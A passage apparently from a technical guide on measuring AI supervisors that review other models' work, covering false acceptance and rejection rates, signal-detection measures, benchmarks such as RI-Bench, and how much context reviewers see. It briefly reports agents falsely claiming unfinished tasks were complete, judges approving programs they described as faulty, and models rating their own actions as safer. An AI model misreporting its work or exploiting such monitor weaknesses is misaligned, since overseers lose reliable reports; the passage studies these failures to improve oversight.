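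The scientists could also leave optional comments on the reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses into 16 categories, and put 16 of them (6%) under "trivial / nitpicking". Because commenting was optional, the scientists' ratings are a better guide to how many of the AI reviewers' criticisms were trivial. They put roughly one in ten of the correct criticisms in the lowest significance category, for points that a review would be better without. They rated nearly three in ten more as only marginally significant, a category that includes typos and matters of style. The line between these categories is blurred, however, since two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

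The scientists complained much more often about severity. In 54 comments, they said that the AI reviewer had objected to something normal in the field, and in another 46 that it had been too harsh or had asked for work outside the paper's scope. Many of the AI's criticisms were true. In one, Claude objected that the statistical models in an ecology paper explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in the data. The scientist replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!", and called 36% impressive. In another, GPT-5.2 asked particle physicists to publish details that their collaboration normally keeps internal.

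Many of these 100 comments seem to describe trivial findings that the reviewer presented as serious flaws, so the 16 comments under "trivial / nitpicking" cover only part of the problem.

### Small points are easier to check

The supervisor in the shop could check the axis label from the report alone, but it couldn't check the query. An objection to the label was therefore less likely to be wrong. This could explain why a reviewer fusses over details but doesn't question the main conclusion.

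One of the papers in the study by Kim and colleagues fits this explanation. It presented images from a powerful new MRI scanner and reported a series of safety tests. Two of the three AI reviewers focused on the safety tests. The scientist who assessed the reviews estimated that these tests took up 70% of Claude's review, although the paper was mainly about how the scanner worked. In the scientist's opinion, the safety material was filler that let the authors avoid discussing the engineering, and the human referees had not been distracted by it. That is one person's view of one paper, but it suggests that whoever writes a report can draw criticism towards a side issue by writing about it at length.

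At Meta, developers complained most about comments on documentation, named constants and repeated code. A model can spot all of these in a few lines, and the system showed it little more than the changed lines. But Wong and colleagues had also listed all three in the prompt as problems to look for, so the model may only have been following instructions. Similarly, the verifiers that Cemri and colleagues saw looking for leftover "TODO" comments may have chosen an easy check or copied a habit from human programmers.

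If this explanation is right, a supervisor should raise fewer trivial points about a report when it can open the underlying data. Kim and colleagues' AI reviewers of scientific papers could open the files and mostly raised significant points, but the study had no comparison group of reviewers without that access.

### A list without a scale

A review is often a list, in which a wrong label takes up as much space as a missing region. The AI reviewers in the *Nature* study had to state each criticism, name its criterion and quote evidence, but they did not have to rate how serious the problem was. The 100 comments about severity are what one would expect if the lack of a severity scale causes overreaction.

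They also show why a scale might not be enough. The ecology reviewer had the right numbers and interpreted them correctly, but it couldn't judge what counts as a good result in ecology, so it would probably have given the problem a high score on any scale.

The system at Meta does have a scale, on which its second model scores each issue from 0 to 10. An incorrect issue gets 0, a minor one such as a matter of style gets 3 to 7, and a major bug or security problem gets 8 to 10. An ordinary Llama model gave documentation issues an average score of 6.28, and after training on developers' feedback it still gave them 6.01. Both averages are near the top of the range for minor issues, although developers had complained that comments about documentation were often worthless.

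Wong and colleagues also tested the model on 200 reviews, half of which developers had liked and half of which they had disliked. The trained model told them apart 62% of the time and the untrained one 56%, where guessing would give 50%, so the scale of severity clearly didn't give the model a reliable sense of what developers cared about. The second model's scores may still have helped to filter the first model's findings. On a separate test set, only 13% of those findings matched problems that engineers had confirmed. After filtering with the scores and a set of hand-written rules, 78% did, though the share of confirmed problems that the system caught fell from 9% to about 1%. It isn't clear how much the scale of severity contributed, because the researchers didn't report the effect of the scores without the rules, and incorrect findings also receive lower scores.

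### Too strict and too lenient at once

The same supervising model can overreact to details and accept wrong conclusions on a single set of tasks, so a middle level of strictness may not correct both mistakes. When Jin and Chen asked Mistral for a bare verdict on the 40 QuixBugs tasks, it rejected 16 of the correct programs and accepted 16 of the faulty ones.

Asking for an explanation and a fix made Mistral stricter but not more accurate. It accepted 5 fewer faulty programs but rejected 9 more correct ones, so it made more mistakes in total. Llama did even worse with that request, accepting 12 of the faulty programs and only 9 of the correct ones. With so few programs, that difference could be chance, but a reviewer that accepts about as many faulty programs as correct ones is useless however strict it is.

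Some models described a fault and then approved the program anyway. Jin and Chen found 147 contradictions between Gemini's verdicts and its explanations, and in 88% of them Gemini approved the program while explaining that it was wrong. GPT-4o tended to do the reverse, rejecting programs it had described as correct.

A supervisor can be right to reject a program but give the wrong reason. When models in the study correctly rejected a faulty program using the longest prompt, their explanations nearly always described the symptom correctly, such as a wrong result, but were much less reliable about the kind of mistake that caused it. On HumanEval, GPT-4o got the symptom right in 98% of cases and the kind of mistake in 59%. In one example, a program for counting digits stopped at the wrong number, and the reviewer described this as a missing step when the programmer only needed to correct one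 value. A worker that trusts such an explanation may add an unnecessary step and leave the wrong value in place.

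## Measuring both errors before relying on a supervisor

A developer can measure how often a supervisor makes each error by giving it some reports known to be sound and others with known flaws that range from subtle to blatant. The supervisor judges each report several times, and the developer records how often it accepts flawed reports, how often it rejects sound ones, and what share of its findings are trivial. These errors are harder to measure in real work, because a false acceptance can go unnoticed and a worker may comply with a false rejection.

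### Collecting reports with known answers

The best test reports come from the workers the supervisor will judge, on tasks where the answer can be checked against something more reliable than another model's opinion. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) is a test of this kind for hardware design. It contains 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Both modules in a pair have the same specification, but simulation shows that one works and the other doesn't. In 97 pairs, the fault is a real mistake by a code-writing model. Engineers inserted the fault by hand in the other 17.

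The reviewing model sees one module at a time. Every specification comes with both a correct and a faulty module, so a high rate of false rejections can't be due to the correct modules having harder specifications. Twelve models together rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. GPT-4.1 accepted 1.8% of the faulty modules and rejected 58.8% of the correct ones, the same kind of bias Jin and Chen found with Python programs.

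The labels used to score reviewers need checking too. Mahmud started with 120 pairs, but six of the modules labeled faulty behaved correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers seemed to miss, so a few wrong labels would have roughly doubled the apparent rate of false acceptance.

### Planting flaws of different severity

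Real failures may be scarce, or may all be of one kind, so a developer will often have to plant some. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and gave the papers to twelve reviewing systems. The planted errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as consistency, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. For example, a subtle numerical error was a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, a clear one was a pair of swapped digits, and a blatant one was a set of percentages that added up to more than 100.

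Each paper had one clean copy and three copies that each contained four planted errors, one of each type. Across the three copies, every combination of type and severity appeared once. The errors were split up because a single copy with all twelve would have been much worse than most real papers, though it would have required fewer reviews. The clean copies showed what reviewers complained about when there were no planted errors.

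Detection rates generally rose with the severity of the error, and the best systems found 57% to 73% of even subtle errors. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A developer who changes the supervisor's model should therefore run the test again.

A supervisor should judge how serious a flaw is by how it affects the conclusion. Reports without mistakes can't show whether the supervisor rejects good work over a trivial flaw, so some of the sound reports in the test should contain harmless mistakes, such as the shop's wrong axis label.

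Planted flaws are probably easier to spot than real ones. Mahmud had both a real bug and a planted one for 42 of the designs. The planted bug was usually a small change, such as a swapped operator. The twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every review system tested also did worse on real mistakes in scientific papers than on contradictions that a model had inserted. A false acceptance rate based only on planted flaws is probably too low, so it helps to include some real failures and report the rates for real and planted flaws separately.

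### Running the supervisor more than once

A model may reach different verdicts on the same report, and one run can't show how often. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined judges that picked the better of two answers. On average, it took 11 trials before the majority verdict had a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 trials. Mahmud's reviewers were more consistent. When three of them judged every module five times, 93% to 94% of the modules got the same verdict all five times. Taking the majority of the five verdicts did not improve accuracy, because the reviewers mostly repeated the same mistakes.

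A supervisor can be consistent for bad reasons. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency when it repeated the same comparisons, but it changed its verdict on 19% of them when the two answers swapped places.

Running a supervisor repeatedly on the same reports is also no substitute for testing it on more reports. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a model looked for a planted flaw in each of 24 medical prediction programs, three times per program, and found it in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each program always agreed, so the researchers counted 24 independent results instead of 72, which gave a wide 95% confidence interval for the detection rate, from 80% to 99%. Three to five runs per report are probably enough to show whether a supervisor's verdicts vary. If the verdicts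 don't vary, the money is better spent on new reports.

### Counting findings as well as verdicts

The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed reports that the supervisor accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound reports that it rejects. If the supervisor can also leave a report undecided, those cases need a separate count.

A supervisor can reach the right verdict and still raise many trivial findings, so its findings need to be measured separately from its verdicts. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) takes code with one known bug and sorts review comments into three groups: comments that identify the bug, valid suggestions about something else, and noise, which includes false or purely speculative comments. A supervisor's trivial findings would mostly be among the valid suggestions. But a valid suggestion can also point to a serious flaw other than the known bug, so someone has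 to check whether each one would change the decision.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors, graded from critical to minor, in 30 documents and programs, then automatically matched the reviewers' findings to them by location and shared keywords. Such matching can't credit a reviewer for finding a real defect that wasn't planted. A person should therefore read at least a sample of the unmatched findings before anyone calls them trivial or false.

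The share of findings that are trivial and the position of the planted flaw in the list are easier to interpret than a single score that gives serious findings more weight. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses such a score for code review, counting a critical finding four times, a high-severity one twice, a medium one once and a low one half. Eight low-severity findings therefore count as much as one critical finding, so a supervisor that lists many trivial details could score as well as one that finds the missing region. The clinical audit recorded the flaw's position, and the flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

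Supervisors sometimes reject a flawed report for the wrong reason. Mahmud checked whether reviewers who called a faulty module faulty had identified the actual bug. They had in 94% of cases overall, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules and correctly explained only 41% of them. The test should therefore record how many flawed reports the supervisor rejects for the right reason.

### Why an approval rate says nothing

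The share of reports that a supervisor approves is the easiest number to collect, but it doesn't measure how well the supervisor tells flawed reports from sound ones. Suppose a supervisor approves 900 of 1,000 reports, and 100 of the 1,000 are flawed. Its approval rate is 90% whether it rejected exactly the 100 flawed reports or rejected 100 sound ones and approved every flawed one.

The approval rate combines three quantities:

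approval rate = share sound × (1 − false rejection rate) + share flawed × false acceptance rate.

If approvals drop from 90% to 80%, the supervisor may have become stricter, or the workers may have become worse. Worker quality can vary widely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that the rate at which agents claimed to have completed unfinished tasks ranged from 13% to 89%, depending on the model.

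Once a test has measured the two error rates, the approval rate becomes useful, because we can solve the equation for the share of reports that are sound:

share sound = (approval rate − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for any model that marks answers as right or wrong. In one example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If it approves 30% of a batch, the best estimate is that the batch contains no right answers. Lee and colleagues calculate that it would take about 200 test answers with known labels to narrow this estimate to a range of less than 10 percentage points.

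### Stricter or better?

In a hypothetical test, supervisor A judges 100 sound and 100 flawed reports. It rejects 5 of the sound ones and 30 of the flawed ones. Because A accepted 70 flawed reports, the developer adds an instruction to be sceptical, and A then rejects 24 sound and 60 flawed reports. It catches twice as many flawed reports but also rejects nearly five times as many sound ones.

To find out whether A has become better at telling the two kinds apart, we can borrow a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. Imagine that the supervisor gives every report a suspicion score and rejects those above some threshold. Flawed reports tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in units of their spread:

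d′ = z(share of flawed reports rejected) − z(share of sound reports rejected).

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A supervisor that rejects both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0. For supervisor A,

before: d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.05) = −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12

after: d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.24) = 0.25 + 0.71 = 0.96.

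The supervisor became stricter but no better at telling sound reports from flawed ones. A second measure, the criterion c, locates the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies both measures to language models, gives c as minus half the sum of the two z values. For A, c falls from 1.08 to 0.23, and a lower value means the supervisor needs less suspicion to reject a report.

With only 100 reports of each kind, the 0.16 drop in d′ could easily be due to chance. The formula also assumes that the suspicion scores of sound and flawed reports are equally spread out. If they aren't, d′ can change when only the threshold moves. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for unequal spreads. Still, these numbers give no evidence that the instruction made A better at telling flawed reports from sound ones.

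A's accuracy on the 200 test reports rises from 62.5% to 68%, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would draw the wrong conclusion. Half of the test reports were flawed, and the share is likely to be much smaller in real use. The table applies the same rejection rates to 1,000 reports, 10% of which are flawed.

| | Flawed reports rejected (of 100) | Sound reports rejected (of 900) | Rejections that are deserved | Accuracy |
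|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 30 | 45 | 40% | 88.5% |
| A, told to be sceptical | 60 | 216 | 22% | 74.4% |

More than three in four of the sceptical supervisor's rejections are now mistakes, so a worker would have some reason to stop taking them seriously. With the instruction, the supervisor catches 30 more flawed reports but wrongly rejects 171 more sound ones, so the instruction is still worthwhile if a false acceptance does more than about six times as much harm as a false rejection. That might be true for a report used to make a medical decision, but probably not for a weekly sales summary.

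The same shift occurs in real models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. When a recommendation came with a detailed account of how the worker had checked it, the models' false rejection rate rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Their d′ did not fall (2.42 without the account and 2.66 with it), so they could still tell good recommendations from bad ones but had become too ready to reject. A developer who saw only the accuracy might have bought a more capable model, when the existing ones needed a different threshold.

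### Changing one thing at a time

A test with known answers measures how often a supervisor errs. To find out what triggers the errors, a developer can use a paired design, in which the supervisor judges the same case twice with one property of the worker's material changed. If the verdicts differ by more than they do between identical runs, that property is responsible. In the shop, the supervisor could judge the same data and explanation with and without the sentence saying that all checks passed.

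Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, used this approach to build RI-Bench. The initials stand for "role integrity", by which they mean that an agent in charge actually carries out the duties of its role. In each test, a model plays a senior official and can open a folder of files that its subordinates have supposedly supplied. There are three settings, all based on public records:

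- An area chair at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reads a submitted paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, and recommends acceptance or rejection. A program chair reads the same files and the recommendation, and makes the decision. In one version, three reviews full of specific points support the decision that the conference really made, and one generic review opposes it. In the other version, three generic reviews oppose the real decision and one specific review supports it.
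- A judge rules on a case from the US Supreme Court. One side's lawyer misstates a procedural fact, such as what the lower court decided, but the case record in the folder is correct. The false statement comes from the winning side in one version and from the losing side in the other.
- The chair of a UK parliamentary committee writes a report based on evidence from witnesses. The researchers rewrote a key claim by each of two witnesses so that it carried two limitations, such as a small sample or a short time period. Both claims sit in the same folder, so this setting has only one version.

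Eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, worked through every case with each of two prompts. One prompt gave only the role and the task, and the other also listed the role's duties. This produced 12,392 episodes. The table gives the combined results for all eight models.

| | Role and task only | Duties stated |
|---|---|---|
| Program chair sides with three generic reviews against the real decision | 48% | 28% |
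| Chair reaches that same verdict from the paper alone | 31% | 34% |
| Program chair sides with three specific reviews that support the real decision | 99% | 91% |
| Judge repeats the false fact | 3% | 3% |
| Judge points out and rejects the false fact | 9% | 25% |
| Committee report cites a claim but drops both limitations | 47% | 33% |

### Following a majority

The baseline for the 48% is 31%, because a chair that saw no reviews would have disagreed with the conference's real decision on 31% of the papers and sided with the generic majority on those by coincidence. The reviews therefore added about 17 percentage points. The effect ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 47 points for GLM-5.3.

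The two versions of a paper's reviews differ in their scores, their opinions and how specific they are, so Xie and colleagues ran further versions to separate these effects. Removing all the numerical scores made hardly any difference, so the chairs were responding to what the reviews argued. Larger majorities had more influence. In a smaller test with four models and 30 papers, chairs followed a generic majority 28% of the time when it was two to one, 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one. When two specific reviews faced two generic ones, the chairs leaned towards the specific side. They could apparently recognise the better-argued reviews, but followed the weaker ones when there were enough of them.

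Stating the duties reduced majority following to 28%, slightly below what the paper alone would have produced. It also made the chairs less willing to follow a majority that had argued well. This is supervisor A's pattern, but the effect differed between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement with the generic majority fell from 51% to 25%, but its agreement with the specific majority also fell, from 99% to 84%. If we treat the conference's decisions as correct, its d′ dropped from roughly 2.3 to 1.7, so it became stricter but no better at telling the two majorities apart. GLM-5.3 showed a real improvement, since its agreement with the generic majority fell from 71% to 33% and it still agreed with the specific one every time. A developer who adds a list of duties to a supervisor's prompt has to test it on sound reports too, because these two outcomes look alike when only weak reports are tested.

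### False facts and lost limitations

The judges repeated the planted false fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. They probably repeated it so rarely because it conflicted with a record they could open. But these were Supreme Court cases, and the models may have remembered some of them from training, so the low rate doesn't prove that the judges checked the record.

Stating the duties left this rate unchanged, but it nearly tripled the share of rulings that pointed out the lawyer's mistake. In a system of agents, a supervisor that silently replaces a worker's false fact with the right one protects its own result, but the worker isn't told about the mistake and may repeat it in the next report.

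The committee chairs did much worse, dropping both of the witness's stated limitations in 47% of the claims they cited. The rate was 20% for Claude Opus 5 and 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. A supervisor that does this can receive a sound report and pass on a flawed one, for example by turning "sales fell in the 12 shops we checked" into "sales fell". A test that records only verdicts would miss this error, because the supervisor judged the report's conclusion correctly.

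When the prompt stated their duties, the chairs cited more claims and lost the limitations less often. To check that the chairs hadn't just chosen easier claims, Xie and colleagues looked at the 723 claims that a model had cited with both prompts. Among these, the share that lost their limitations fell from 46% to 33%.

General ability did not predict the results well. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on an independent capability index, but came last when Xie and colleagues averaged results across the three settings without the stated duties.

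### Did the program chair defer to the area chair?

When the reviews contained a generic majority and the prompt gave only the role and task, the program chair's decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Xie and colleagues conclude that the tendency to follow the majority starts with the area chair and passes through the program chair almost unchanged. The program chair added little as a safeguard, but this agreement alone doesn't prove that it deferred to the area chair.

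Both chairs had read the same paper, the same three reviews and the same author reply, and the same model apparently played both roles. Two copies of a model might therefore agree on most of these papers even if they never communicated. The two chairs agreed in 891 of 939 cases, even when the prompt told the program chair to overrule a recommendation that merely counted votes. The program chair may have ignored its instructions, or it may have reached the same view through its own judgment, particularly since the area chair had received its own list of duties.

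To separate these explanations, researchers could also have the program chair decide once without seeing any recommendation and once after they had reversed the recommendation. Its decisions would change with the recommendation if it deferred, but would mostly stay the same if it decided independently.

### How far the RI-Bench numbers can be trusted

Each decision in the conference results ends with a plain "accept" or "reject", so there is little doubt about what the chairs decided, but it is less clear that they were wrong. The conference's real decision is only a reference point. When two machine-learning specialists examined four of the papers, one thought the generic majority's side was better grounded on all four, and the other thought so on three. However, they found the lone reviewer's individual points accurate more often. Some of the chairs that followed the majority may therefore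 have been right, though four papers is a small sample.

In the other two settings, another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read each ruling or report and labelled what had happened to the false fact or the limitations. Three people labelled a sample of the same texts. The model agreed moderately well with their majority view (a kappa of 0.63 for the rulings and 0.68 for the reports), but the three people agreed only weakly with each other. One thought 14% of the cited claims had lost both limitations, and another thought 85% had. The majority confirmed only 5 of 15 rulings in which Gemini had labelled the judge as repeating the false fact.

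So the 47% depends heavily on what a reader counts as keeping a limitation. It is more useful for comparing models under one reading than as an absolute rate, and even the improvement from stating the duties disappears under one annotator's reading. Before measuring the same error in a supervisor, a developer should write down what counts as a lost limitation and check that two people can apply the rule consistently.

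Each model also handled each version of a case only once with each prompt. When Xie and colleagues later repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 difficult cases per setting, its average score was 8 percentage points higher with one prompt and 12 with the other, although the prompts and the software running the agent were the same.

RI-Bench has no version without a hierarchy, so we can't tell whether being in charge contributes to these errors. The same model might be just as easily swayed by three weak reviews, or omit just as many limitations, if it were only asked to summarise the folder. The subordinates' texts were also fixed in advance, so the senior agent couldn't ask a reviewer for evidence or send a report back, as a real supervisor can.

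## Choosing what the supervisor sees

In the shop, the supervisor read a short report and approved the wrong explanation. A developer could respond by showing the supervisor less, because a supervisor without the worker's account is less influenced by the worker's framing. The developer could instead show it more, because a supervisor with only a summary has no grounds to disagree with the conclusion and focuses on whatever small points the summary contains.

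Both arguments can be right, because "less context" can mean any of three cuts:

- The supervisor doesn't see the worker's conversation and reasoning, only the finished work and the evidence.
- The supervisor gets a summary in place of the raw evidence, such as a paragraph about the sales data without the data.
- The supervisor doesn't see the worker's conclusion, at least at first.

The argument about framing applies to the reasoning and the conclusion, which are the persuasive parts of a report, while the argument about having no grounds to disagree applies to the evidence. An ordinary report has both problems, since it leaves out most of the evidence but keeps the conclusion and often some of the reasoning. A developer who gives the supervisor only a short summary to keep it independent has removed the evidence it needs in order to disagree.

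### Replacing the evidence with a summary

This cut should increase false acceptances, because some flaws don't show up in a summary. If the filter had been correct and sales had really dipped for the season, the worker could have sent an identical report. A supervisor that reads only the report can't tell the two cases apart, however capable it is. Trivial findings should increase too, since the supervisor can check little except the wording and the chart.

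Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this with agents that worked in simulated medical records, where they looked up laboratory results and ordered drugs. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight models judged the correct and faulty runs separately. Their score was

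Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged,

so a judge that flags everything scores 0, and so does a judge that flags nothing. If an error changes nothing that the judge can see, the judge will on average flag both versions equally often, and the expected Δ is 0.

The table shows what happened as the judges saw more, using the prompt that told them to check each step.

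| What the judge saw | Δ, error left the final answer unchanged | Δ, error changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The judges couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones when they saw only the task and the final answer, even if the error had changed the answer. A wrong laboratory value looks as plausible as the right one to a judge that has no record to compare it with.

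But these judges also flagged more than half of the correct runs, and whether they flagged a run had nothing to do with whether it was right. A supervisor that lacks evidence may therefore reject many correct runs as well as accept incorrect ones. Ghafouri didn't sort the judges' complaints by importance, so we can't tell whether they focused on trivial details, and that part of the argument seems to be untested.

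*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared judges with and without source material on seven public benchmarks. In one example, a system had retrieved three passages about home extensions and told a user that it couldn't determine the cost of a second floor from them. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

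Using a more expensive judge didn't make up for missing source documents. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on checking claims against documents. The most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

But the supervisor doesn't need everything the worker read. A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its recall (the share of real errors it found). Extra material can make the judge less accurate. Recall fell by 2 to 5 points when the researchers mixed the source with ten irrelevant documents. A plausible but wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

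A developer can save context by giving the supervisor an excerpt of the source, but it matters who chooses the excerpt and how. The 11% was the part of the source nearest to the claims under review. In the shop, the data nearest to "the fall is seasonal" might be last year's sales, and an excerpt of those would leave out the missing region. An excerpt chosen this way is probably better at catching a claim that contradicts the source than a possibility the worker never considered.

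Kumar and colleagues also varied four inputs separately. Providing the source accounted for the whole gain in detected errors. Stating the work's requirements reduced false complaints the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. A judge that doesn't know what the work is for has to supply its own standards, which could lead it to make trivial complaints as well as false ones.

Feedback from a judge without the relevant material can make the work worse. In a test of following instructions, a system that revised its answers on the advice of a judge that had not seen the task went from meeting 84% of the constraints to meeting 70%. A system that was told to revise but given no criticism reached 87%. A judge that has not seen the task is an extreme case, but another judge that saw the user's request without the constraints did nearly as much damage. Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions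 beforehand, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the bar they had set, so the measurements deserve more trust than the theory behind them.

A supervisor can also be given the wrong kind of evidence. *DeepPresenter* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write presentation slides as web-page code. Some faults, such as overlapping text, are hard to see in the code and appear only when a browser draws the slide. Removing the agents' tool for inspecting the results lowered the average quality score from 4.44 to 4.32 out of 5 with Gemini 3 Pro, and from 4.19 to 3.82 with a small model trained for the task. These agents were checking their own work, but a supervisor that reads a query without seeing what it returns would have the same difficulty.

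### Removing the worker's conversation and reasoning

A supervisor that doesn't see the worker's reasoning should accept fewer wrong conclusions, because it doesn't follow the steps that led the worker to them. It could overreact to trivial details either less or more often. It has fewer minor details to object to, but it also can't see why the worker made choices that look odd, so it may object to something the worker did on purpose.

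The last two rows of Ghafouri's table are a fairly clean test of this cut, because the judges had the same evidence in both and only the agent's reasoning was added or removed. Seeing the reasoning made no difference to how well they detected errors that left the answer unchanged. It reduced their detection of misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because it made the wrong value seem more credible. These judges therefore lost little or nothing by not seeing the reasoning, as long as they had the evidence.

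Other results suggest that the effect depends on the judge. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had models rate the same answer with and without seeing the messages other agents had sent to the agent that wrote it. The messages made some judges more generous and others harsher, even after the researchers removed ratings in which the judge and agent came from the same model family. In the restaurant test by Chen and colleagues, a detailed account of the worker's checking made the judges more likely to reject, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about framing.

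Most tests of withholding the earlier conversation from a reviewer involve a model that reviews its own work. They compare its review in the session that produced the work with its review in a fresh context, a new session without that conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judged an action to be safer and more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when they saw it in a fresh context. Just telling the model that it was the author had a very weak effect. A line in the prompt saying that someone else did the work may therefore be a poor substitute for a new session.

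### Testing review in a fresh context

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh context helps a model find errors. The test used the 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors that Song later reused to compare different models. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced all 30, and it reviewed each one three times in each of four ways, for 360 reviews in total.

One of the four was a second review in the same session, included as a control in case a fresh session helped only because the model looked at the work again. The table omits one run of single self-reviews, which Song later excluded. F1 combines the first two columns into one score.

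| Type of review | Planted errors caught | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did reliably better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single self-review was only 1.5 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.26). In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. The self-review run was excluded because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so the model may not have produced them. With that run included, all three differences would be statistically significant.

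The control for reviewing twice also has problems. Song's later study gives the prompt for the second review, which told the model that it might have missed something and should focus on parts it had not criticised before. Jin and Chen's results suggest that such a request can itself produce false findings. In addition, the fresh reviews were often in English and the same-session reviews in Korean, but the scoring program compared both with Korean notes.

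The later study also tested whether a fresh session leads the model to find different errors. In two fresh reviews of the same piece, 52% of the errors caught by either were caught by both. The overlap between a fresh review and a same-session one was 60%, so changing the context doesn't seem to have changed which errors the model noticed. Reviews by models from other companies overlapped less with the fresh reviews, at 37% to 46%.

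Pairs of reviews gave a similar result. In the first run, a self-review and its repeat together caught 35% of the planted errors. Two fresh reviews caught 30% to 43%, depending on the run, and one fresh review plus one by GPT-5.4 caught 45% to 57%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than two different ones.

The fresh reviews contained fewer findings that matched no planted error, 3.1 per piece against 4.2 for a single self-review. They also caught more of the critical errors (40% against 32%) and fewer of the minor ones (18% against 22%). A developer would want this shift, but Song didn't test whether the differences could be due to chance. Across all four types of review, the model labelled 70% of its own unmatched findings as minor, so many may have been trivial, though some could be real errors that nobody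 had planted.

### DeepPresenter's isolated critic

Zheng and colleagues also used a fresh context, but to improve the training data for their small slide-making model. Gemini 3 Pro made the slides for this data. After it inspected a draft, a critic running on the same model examined the draft in a separate context without the slide-maker's history. The critic wrote its objections in the first person, and the system inserted them into the slide-maker's context as if they were the slide-maker's own thoughts.

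On the same 300 runs, the critic flagged 308 layout problems, compared with 212 when the agent checked its own work, and 101 rendering failures, compared with 43. The researchers take this as evidence that an agent tends to excuse defects in what it has just made, but they don't report how many of the critic's extra findings were correct. The critic's prompt also listed what to look for, so the separate context may not explain the whole difference.

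Zheng and colleagues also tested what the critic contributes by training one copy of the small model on 300 runs with the critic and another on 300 runs without it. The average score rose from 3.82 to 4.02 with the critic and to 3.94 without it. They give no estimate of how much of this 0.08-point difference, on a five-point scale, could be due to chance.

The ablation measures the value of learning from criticised runs, so it is only indirect evidence for the value of a critic that reviews finished work. Zheng and colleagues left the critic out of the final system, partly to reduce cost and partly because agents don't always make the changes a critic calls for.

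### What developers of agents report

Two companies recommend fresh-context review from experience with coding agents. Neither account is an experiment, and both companies sell the agents they describe.

Anthropic's best practices guide for Claude Code advises developers to use a reviewer that sees only the code changes and the criteria for judging them, not the reasoning behind them. It warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, so withholding the reasoning doesn't by itself prevent trivial findings. The guide recommends asking the reviewer to report only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. It also recommends that the agent doing the work show evidence, such as a command and its output, instead of claiming success.

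*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Cognition, where a coding agent called Devin passes its work to a separate reviewing agent. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. Cognition found that this works best when the two agents share no context beforehand. Yan says this is partly because models miss more details as their context grows, and partly because a reviewer without the original instructions can question bad instructions, such as a user's request for an insecure design. Yan gives no figures for reviewers that did share context, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

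Cognition's reviewer has enough evidence, though, because it starts from the changed code and looks up whatever else it needs. Its findings then go back to the coding agent, which has the user's request and can filter out irrelevant objections.

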